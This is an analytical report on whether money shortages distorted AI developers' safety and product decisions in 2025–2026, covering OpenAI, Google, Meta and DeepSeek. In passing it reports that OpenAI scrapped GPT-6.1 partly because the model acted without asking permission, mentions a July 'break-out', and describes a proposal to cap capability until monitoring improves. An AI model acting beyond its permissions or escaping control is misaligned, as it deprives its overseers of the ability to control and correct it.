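| Date in 2026 | Models and safety | Money |
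|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week training pause | |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| During September | | It seeks $30 billion and corrects its annualised revenue to $50 billion |
| 20 September | It pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 28 September | News breaks that it has scrapped GPT-6.1 | |
| 22 October | | It has cut its valuation to $1.25 trillion |
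| 31 October | | CNBC confirms the cut in the target to $20 billion |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 | |
| 1 December | | The round is still open, and the forecast burn is $45 billion |

Every delay came before the public learned that investors were reluctant. The delays therefore show that OpenAI followed its safety rules when doing so was expensive, but not that it would follow them while struggling to raise money.

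By September, OpenAI's executives knew, though the public did not, that revenue was well below the figure they had given investors, and they were trying to raise $30 billion. Scrapping an improved model at that point tested how they acted under financial pressure, though the test was milder than the same decision would have been in November.

OpenAI's caution about safety may also have contributed to its shortage of money, whereas the usual argument assumes that money troubles weaken safety. OpenAI had expected annualised revenue to grow by about 40 per cent in the fourth quarter, from $50 billion to $70 billion or more. The missing $20 billion a year is about $1.7 billion a month. GPT-6.1 would have reached customers in October, and without it OpenAI had no new leading model until the middle of November. Nobody can say how much of the growth GPT-6.1 would have brought in.

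Caution may also have helped with investors. Friar said on 3 December that investors' biggest concern was trust, ahead of how OpenAI would make money from its many consumers. Another break-out like the one in July could have ended the funding round. A company that needs investors' approval has reasons to hurry, but also to avoid a visible disaster.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) ("After Anthropic, OpenAI also calls for putting the brakes on AI"). They wanted common safety standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that no developer pass an agreed level of capability until its monitoring was good enough. He suggested measuring capability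 partly by how accurately a model predicts text.

苏 (2026) reports in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again") that some critics suspected OpenAI of trying to gain time. The suspicion is reasonable because a limit on everyone's models helps whichever company can least afford its next model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was rich, and it says it delayed the first stage of training its own next model by six weeks.

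### Was GPT-6.2 rushed?

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first leading model OpenAI released after its funding trouble became public, so it is the best test of whether that trouble affected a launch. It did very well on some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, up from GPT-6 Astra's 63 per cent. In Artificial Analysis's tests of coding agents, however, GPT-6.2 only matched GPT-6 and came behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

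People who had tried the model before its release disliked it. The investor Matt Shumer said it was almost unusable for really complicated work, and that he had never given a model a bad review before. Theo Browne, a software developer, published a long letter he had sent OpenAI during testing explaining why he hated the model. On launch day, Altman called the model very intelligent but admitted that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use and work with.

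Customers seem to have been less keen on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra. 虎嗅网 cites estimates of spending on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9 per cent of that spending in the week to 3 December, compared with 23.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its launch.

None of this proves that OpenAI hurried. Browne's letter and Altman's admission show that the company knew about the problem and launched anyway, but it may have done so because it thought the model was good enough. Before GPT-5.2's release, employees reportedly asked for more time and executives overruled them. No similar report has emerged about GPT-6.2, nor has any report that OpenAI shortened the model's tests.

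The release dates give little support to the idea that OpenAI rushed. GPT-6.2 came 75 days after GPT-6 and 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1, while GPT-5.2 had followed its predecessor in less than a month. The day after GPT-6.2 launched, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, but the two pauses and the abandoned model make it believable.

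OpenAI had financial reasons to launch GPT-6.2 in November. Its funding round was still open, its revenue had stopped growing, and a strong model might have helped with both. It also had competitive reasons, since Google released Gemini 4 Neon one day after GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month. These reasons all favoured a November launch, so we can't tell from the date which of them mattered.

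Competition also explains part of the poor reception. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tied with Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 40 per cent as much per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as that model at 40 per cent of its price. Google followed in October with Gemini 4 Argon, which cost developers a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra did. A model as pleasant to use as GPT-6 would therefore have been received less well in November than in September.

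The awkwardness may even have come from OpenAI's safety work, though this is only a guess. GPT-6.1 had failed partly because it acted without asking permission, and overcorrecting for that could make a model tiresome to work with. On the available evidence, GPT-6.2 was a disappointing product, but nothing shows that a lack of money was the cause.

### Changing the benchmark figures

Critics saw a possible sign of distortion in the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different test results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. In the table below, hallucination means stating invented information as fact.

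| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, advanced mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, advanced mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploiting software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

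Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6 per cent throughout, so for some hours the page made Astra's lead over Anthropic's model look twice as large as in the first version. But other changes were unfavourable to OpenAI. Two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points, and the higher figure for Sol's hacking ability made Astra's improvement look smaller.

OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model and how it is tested. It said it had made corrections so the numbers would be its best estimates of what users could get. OpenAI had first blamed the page's withdrawal on a software bug, and then on an internet outage. It later said the reason was unrelated to the figures but would not disclose it.

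Outside experts disagreed about how suspicious this was. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical report barely described its hallucination test and didn't give the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on such tests at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because the model and its settings often change in the last days before a launch.

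The pattern looks more like haste than deceit. A company trying to mislead would have little reason to restore Astra's worse hallucination rate within a day, or to raise a rival's medical scores. Haste would be a small example of distortion, since OpenAI would surely have preferred to publish the right numbers the first time. Nobody has connected the pattern to the company's finances. Forlini links it to the race between developers, but notes that confusion over scores could hurt the impression OpenAI wants to make before a public offering.

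### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The second disputed sign, a more serious one, came on 9 October, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that an internal investigation had found that they broke the company's policies on handling sensitive information.

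The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside tester, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

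Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but an outside tester needs candid information from the staff who know a model best. If the researchers are right, the dismissals would matter more than a slightly early release, because other employees would be less likely to report the next problem. OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 less than two weeks earlier had depended on concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

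No one has tied the dismissals to OpenAI's finances either. They happened while it was raising money, but so did almost everything else it did that autumn, and well-funded companies also fall out with their safety staff.

### What had changed by December

The clearest effect of the shortage came only after these decisions. On 4 December the press reported a memo in which Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as OpenAI's most important measure until the company went public. This measure gives less weight to revenue the later it arrives.

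The standard way to calculate this is to divide future revenue by (1 + *r*) once for each month of waiting, where *r* is the monthly discount rate. Suppose *r* is 5 per cent, an invented figure. A feature that will earn $70 million next month counts as about $67 million. A research project that will earn $200 million in two years counts as only $62 million, so staff should choose the feature. An ordinary company discounts the future by far less. At 1 per cent a month, the research project would count as $158 million, more than twice as much as the feature.

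The memo fits the argument for distortion better than anything OpenAI did to its models in the autumn. Executives told staff to favour early revenue until the company reached a specific financial goal, the public offering. Each week that testing delays a launch now counts as lost revenue, even if every customer waits. But Brockman's instruction was about which commercial work to do first. It did not change OpenAI's safety requirements, and no major release has yet followed it.

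Some evidence also fits the view that financial pressure sharpens developers' performance. On 2 December OpenAI reversed its decision to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk, one of the company's fiercest opponents. A richer OpenAI might have given up the customer over its old quarrel with Musk. OpenAI had also begun selling its business version of ChatGPT through Amazon's cloud marketplace, and it expanded a deal to supply the staff of the software company Salesforce.

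OpenAI's cash burn rose as its funding tightened, and it kept paying for its own chip and for consumer hardware. In October the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, 62 per cent more than in September. That use may be worthwhile, because each active researcher was also running more experiments. But the shortage of money had not yet led OpenAI to drop its weaker projects or economise on computing, and the company had responded mainly by seeking more funding.

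## Google and Meta: developers with large cash reserves

Google and Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for users and researchers, but they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. In March 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, held about $95 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Meta held about $70 billion. A failed model would not have bankrupted either company, so fear of running out of money can't have been why either one rushed a release.

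### Google's alarm after ChatGPT

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 the company had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it to the public, partly because a chatbot that invented facts could damage Google's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red". They feared people would ask a chatbot instead of using Google's search engine, which brought in most of the company's revenue.

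Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented one built on OpenAI's technology. In an advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had done in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8 per cent that day, losing about $100 billion in value. Some employees complained on an internal message board that Google had rushed the announcement.

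Alphabet made a profit of $60 billion in 2022 and had about $114 billion in reserve. ChatGPT threatened its search business, and so its finances in the long run, but Alphabet easily had enough money to take another day to check an advertisement. Google was worried about looking slow next to Microsoft, which is competitive rather than financial pressure.

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced inaccurate historical images, including Nazi soldiers of several races. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company had messed up, mostly because it hadn't tested the feature thoroughly enough. Google could easily have paid for more testing, so something other than a shortage of money distorted its performance.

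The alarm also helped Google. In April 2023 it merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined group built the Gemini models. For years, Google had had the money and the people to launch something like ChatGPT. Its large cash reserve may have let it delay, though its caution about LaMDA was also partly justified, as Bard's problems soon showed.

### How Google recovered, slipped and recovered again

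By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had matched OpenAI's o3 at the top of the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025). Google's May update had done worse than the March version on some tests, but the June update fixed this. Google released Gemini 3 in November, which prompted OpenAI's code red. Gemini 3.1 Pro later led the index by four points at less than half its rivals' cost, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

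Google then fell behind. For more than seven months it released no new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash range, while OpenAI and Anthropic released several. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30 on a harder version of the index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, matched Astra's score. Google was one of the world's richest companies throughout those seven months, so its money did not prevent the slump and does not explain why the slump ended when it did.

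Argon was the first of four models Google released in seven weeks. On 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the latest version of the index with a score of 59, nine points above Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, which put it third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

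This pace could be a sign of haste. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026; roughly, "Can Gemini 4 Carbon save Google's face?") notes that Carbon came out only two weeks after paying users got access to Argon and about three hours before Alphabet presented its quarterly results. One user wished Google had skipped Argon. Developers also found Carbon two to four times slower.

Carbon's reliability gives less cause for concern. When it didn't know an answer, it guessed wrongly 11 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Argon and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Google also held Carbon back from the public and gave it first to a few cybersecurity organisations and other partners. Security concerns may not have been the only reason, because Carbon was slow and expensive to run for a billion users. Neon was slightly stronger, nearly twice as fast and 25 per cent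 cheaper per unit of text at standard prices, and Google released it to everyone at once.

### What the money paid for

Google has designed its own AI chips for more than a decade. In mid-2025, Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* judged Google's infrastructure to be in many respects the best in the world, because the company builds everything from chips to networks to models. Gemini also had the most attractive prices of any leading model. But working with in-house chips may cause Google's engineers to miss tools and ideas that other companies develop around Nvidia's chips.

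Google also used its reserves to fund research that took years to produce anything it could sell. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed the group. An independent laboratory in that position would have had to find new investors or close. DeepMind's researchers went on to solve much of the problem of predicting protein shapes, which won two of them a share of a Nobel Prize. The laboratory later helped build Gemini.

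A developer with large cash reserves can also attract customers with discounts, which are easy to mistake for efficiency. Google's Argon used 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task to match GPT-6 Astra, which used 27,000. Google launched Argon at half price, so each task cost $1.99, compared with $3.26 for Astra. At its standard price, Argon would have been the more expensive model, at $3.98 per task. Google's later announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), again emphasised low cost, but Neon used about 15 per cent more tokens than Carbon, so the whole saving came from a lower price per token. Outsiders can't tell whether that price reflects cheaper chips or a subsidy from advertising.

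The comparison with Astra somewhat supports the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, because OpenAI was short of chips and its model needed less than half as much text. But Anthropic had also been short of chips for much of the year, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 173,000 tokens per task on the next version of the index, compared with 123,000 for Carbon. Token counts are a rough guide to efficiency, since larger models need more computation per token.

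By late 2026 even Alphabet was spending more cash than its operations produced. Its capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was 121 per cent of operating cash flow, so the company raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and $28.7 billion by selling notes. The $9.1 billion shortfall is about $3 billion a month, roughly two thirds of OpenAI's rate of cash burn since April.

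Alphabet was still in a far safer position than OpenAI. Its operations brought in about $42 billion that quarter, so it could have ended the shortfall by building fewer data centres, whereas OpenAI would still have lost money. A rich developer can also ignore investors for longer than a poor one, though not indefinitely. Alphabet's shareholders disliked the spending, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that the shares fell 12.64 per cent the next day. That was a steeper fall than after the Bard mistake.

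### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it available to free users within days. It did not publish a *model card*, the equivalent of OpenAI's system card, until 16 April. Critics thought this first card was late and lacked detail. It gave few results from tests for dangerous abilities and did not mention Google's safety framework.

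Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model, which the company still considered experimental, became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise to be open about how it tests its models, which it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

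If Google's account is right, it tested the model before release and delayed only the model card, which is much less serious than skipping a test. But calling a model "experimental" is a weak justification for the delay when anyone can use it. For three weeks, users had to rely on Google's assurance that the model was safe. Publishing the card sooner would have taken a few weeks of staff time at most, so a shortage of money can't explain the delay. Google was either in a hurry to launch or didn't consider the card urgent.

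### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta had been close to the frontier in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Like Meta's other models of the time, it had *open weights*, meaning anyone could download and run it. Meta released the next generation, Llama 4, on Saturday 5 April 2025. It advertised that one of the new models, Maverick, had placed second on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes.

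Meta had submitted an experimental variant tuned for conversation, so users had voted on a different version from the one they could download. The variant gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta's announcement mentioned this only in small print. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed their rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed some of the poor results on early problems at the services running the models.

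Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different models for different tests. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta also postponed a larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth.

Meta was trying to protect its standing, but the episode damaged it. Meta had made $62 billion in profit the year before and gave the Llama models away, so second place on a leaderboard brought in little money directly. The ranking mattered to Meta because developers and researchers pay attention to leaderboards.

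### Why Meta's money didn't buy a leading model sooner

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg personally contacted hundreds of potential hires, including researchers, and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Stratechery. Meta hired Apple's head of AI models, Ruoming Pang, with a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Stratechery's *Tech Philosophy and AI Opportunity* explains such offers by pointing out that every developer was trying to build much the same thing, so a researcher valuable to one was valuable to all.

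Some candidates still hesitated. People familiar with their views told the Journal that repeated reorganisations had left them unsure who was in charge of what. Some who refused also thought Zuckerberg's goal of "superintelligence" was vague and that he had no specific plan beyond hiring. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had come to a similar conclusion after interviewing Zuckerberg, feeling that he had more ideas than Zuckerberg did about what AI could do for Meta's business.

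Tijmen Blankevoort, a scientist who worked on Llama, described related problems in an essay he wrote as he left Meta in mid-2025. He complained of a culture of fear, with constant performance reviews and layoffs, and thought that most of his colleagues didn't know what their mission was. His account fits the candidates' doubts, though departing employees often have grievances.

LeCun's explanation bears most directly on the effects of pressure. He told the Financial Times that as Zuckerberg pushed the Llama group to move faster, it stuck to safe, proven methods and neglected new ideas from Meta's researchers, which he thought was how a company falls behind. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's theory of threat rigidity predicts the same response to pressure, and it happened at a company with tens of billions of dollars in reserve. But LeCun isn't a neutral witness. He had just left to found a company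 based on a different approach to AI, and he had long argued that language models were a dead end.

Time was another constraint, because a new group has to choose a design, build its tools and train several smaller models before it attempts a large one. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta's new laboratory took nine months to release its first model. Meta presented that model as a test of a redesigned architecture on which it would build larger ones. More money might have shortened that period slightly but could not have eliminated it.

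### The Muse models

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was Meta's first without open weights. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 on the index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta then released a stronger version roughly every month from July to September, and a new model, Muse Wonder, in October.

| 2026 | Meta's model | Its score | Leading model's score |
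|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | 66 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 |

The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the September scores from its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and Muse Wonder's from its *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Artificial Analysis changed the index several times during the year, so scores in different rows aren't comparable. For example, a preview of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September but scores 37 on a later version of the index.

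Meta's models therefore didn't get worse in the autumn. The gap grew from 5 points to 21 partly because harder tests spread the best models further apart. The newer tests also give more weight to long tasks that require software tools, which Muse Spark was not especially good at from the start. Still, Meta looked much closer to the frontier in September than in November. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored at least 13 points higher. But Muse Wonder beat Gemini 4 Carbon on one test of lengthy office work, and the score of 44 doesn't cover Meta's second version, Muse Wonder Full.

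Meta has done better with cheap models. In September, no model scoring 59 or more cost less per task than Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Ember, released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for a third of the cost. Part of that saving came from a low price for text the model has already processed, which Meta may be subsidising. But Muse Ember also used about a third as many output tokens as Haiku, so part of the saving came from efficiency. Meta's case shows that a company can build an efficient model without being short of money. Meta had fallen behind on quality, which gave it good reason to compete on price, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes it as repositioning itself to do so.

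### Similar reserves, different results

Cash alone doesn't determine how well a developer performs. Google and Meta released their spring 2025 models 11 days apart. Google's model went to the top of the rankings, while Meta's was an embarrassment to the company. Alphabet was richer, but Meta's profit for a single year was larger than the record $40 billion funding round that OpenAI had just announced. By November 2026, Google was four points behind the leader and Meta was 21 behind. Anthropic had stayed ahead of Meta on a much smaller budget until 2026.

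Meta fell behind while it had large cash reserves. The laboratory it set up in 2025 started behind its competitors, but the company as a whole did not. Meta had founded a respected AI research group in 2013, and Llama 3.1 had been competitive less than a year before Llama 4.

Google already had one of the world's leading research groups, its own chips, and enormous amounts of data from YouTube and the web. These advantages probably explain most of the difference between the two companies. But Google had paid for many of them, often ten years before it needed them. The comparison suggests that a cash reserve is most useful to a company that spends it patiently. Meta tried to buy similar advantages in one summer, after Google had spent a decade building them, and paid far more per researcher.

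Apple also had plenty of cash but chose to spend little of it on AI. Bloomberg, as quoted by Stratechery, reported that Apple bought AI chips slowly and that competitors had taken much of the supply by the time it wanted more. As a result, its models took longer to train. According to Stratechery, Apple held back because AI posed little immediate danger to iPhone sales. Google and Meta, which had more to lose, moved faster.

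Competitive pressure can evidently also distort decisions without financial pressure. The Bard advertisement, the untested image feature and the leaderboard entry were all mistakes that a little more time or candour would have prevented, and all came from companies with more cash than they could quickly spend. A rushed release at OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore poor evidence of money trouble. A shortage of money might still make such mistakes more common, but a handful of cases at two companies is too few to measure that.

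The clearest benefit of Meta's money was a second attempt. A start-up that had launched Llama 4 would have found it very hard to raise billions of dollars two months later, but Meta could replace its leaders, change its architecture and wait most of a year for a new model, which came within five points of the best. The same freedom may also have let the earlier confusion go on for so long, since a poorer company would have had to explain its lack of a plan to investors before they gave it more money.

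## Developers short of chips or money: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Inflection and Character.AI

People who think scarcity makes AI developers better often point to DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, though it was short of chips rather than money. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests and that anyone could download. Investors concluded that good AI might need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

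A developer running out of money has to please investors or find customers quickly. One that can't get enough chips has to train smaller models or use its chips more efficiently, but it can take its time if its owner is patient.

### A rich owner and too few chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview he gave in July 2024, values the fund at $8 billion and says the fund paid for everything DeepSeek did. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said. He said the problem was American bans on shipping advanced chips to China, and that he had no plans to raise outside money in the near future.

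DeepSeek had more chips than most Chinese start-ups. High-Flyer owned 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, and the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek could also use more than 50,000 newer ones. Even so, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to learning less from their data.

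DeepSeek's researchers also had time to explore. One of the company's most important inventions, a way of saving memory, began as a young researcher's personal interest, and the company then gave a team months to make it work. DeepSeek had no consumer app to promote, and Liang said research would always come first. Its early success is therefore evidence about how engineers perform with too few chips, but it is very little evidence about how they perform when they fear running out of money.

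### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing power

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways the company reduced the computing V3 needed.

V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for each token. Most of its 671 billion parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. V3 scores how well each expert suits the token and uses only the few that score highest, so it uses about 37 billion parameters per token. The amount of arithmetic depends mostly on the parameters in use, so V3 needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an equally large model that uses all its parameters for every token. It still needs enough memory to store all 671 billion.

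This design wastes chips if the model keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually dealt with this by penalising uneven choices during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. Its software lowered the number when an expert was overloaded and raised it when the expert was underused. The adjustment affected only which experts the model chose, not how much weight it gave their outputs.

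The second saving is in the memory used to store information about earlier text. To produce the next token, a language model uses all the previous ones, and it normally stores two long lists of numbers for each of them. V3 compresses these into one much shorter list, stores that, and uses it to reconstruct what it needs. This idea began with the young researcher. According to ChinaTalk's translation, it needs only 5 to 13 per cent of the usual memory, so a chip can serve many more users at once or handle much longer documents.

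DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones, which halves the memory those numbers take up and lets the chips work faster. An 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. DeepSeek therefore kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

The American export controls most directly affected communication between the chips DeepSeek used to train V3. These were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the controls. Slow connections are a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, which constantly sends data between chips. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that its chips did calculations while they waited for data, which hid nearly all of the delay. A developer with better chips would have had much less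 reason to do this.

But part of DeepSeek's design came from a company with plenty of chips and money. Google's researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and DeepSeek improved on their approach by using more and smaller experts.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's estimate of V3's training cost became famous, but many people misunderstood it. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one chip.

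| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The hours are plausible. DeepSeek had 2,048 H800 chips in its cluster, so 2,664,000 hours comes to 1,300 hours per chip, or 54 days.

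The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek says the total excludes its earlier research and smaller experiments with designs and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of creating the earlier reasoning model whose answers V3 learned from. Buying 2,048 such chips would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

The total is therefore not comparable with what an American developer spends on research. The $5 billion that OpenAI spent in the months before GPT-5 included experiments, failed runs and work on other models. Dario Amodei offered a fairer comparison in January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests for perhaps a fifth of the training cost, but it came out six months later, and training costs were falling quickly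 for everyone. Amodei was a competitor who wanted stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. V3 was still a real improvement in efficiency, but far less than a thousandfold one.

### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek's models have remained cheap but have fallen further behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it roughly as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own test results had made it look only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip restrictions, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers could not have prepared for the ones that were private.

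V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most similar American model, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's earlier models behind American ones even on cost. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash cost less than a hundredth as much as Claude Fable 5 to run on a set of tests, but much of that gap reflects quality, because Fable is a far stronger model.

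DeepSeek updated the smaller model in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside tests showed good performance for the price but no clear lead in ability. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (roughly, "Index v5 goes live"; 杨, 2026) reports that the model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 36 for Anthropic's small Haiku model. It did better on FrontierCode, a private test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. It scored 28 per cent on that test, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

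DeepSeek gave up its policy of refusing outside money and raised more than 50 billion yuan in the spring of 2026, two fifths of it from Liang himself. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* links the change to growing pressure from rivals, including ByteDance. A second round followed in the autumn. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (roughly, "DeepSeek's hundred-billion-yuan round goes through"; 刘, 2026) puts the two rounds together at about 156.5 billion yuan, or $23 billion, based on press reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed. Liang kept control of the company. Most of the new money seems to be for computing power, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) mentions a large data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia.

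By then money had begun to limit DeepSeek. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates an unofficial record of what Liang told investors that spring. Liang has not confirmed the record. He reportedly said that the company could not afford as much expert-labelled training data as its American rivals, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. But in another answer he reportedly called time the main obstacle and said existing funds were enough to expand as fast as possible.

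Liang also argued more plainly than any American executive that scarcity sharpens developers. He thought DeepSeek was better at controlling costs because its American rivals "don't have to do it" and so never develop the skill. But Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that he also blamed a lack of computing power for all of China's shortcomings in talent, models and applications. If the record is accurate, he believes that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient but also kept it behind.

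### Chinese start-ups that needed investors

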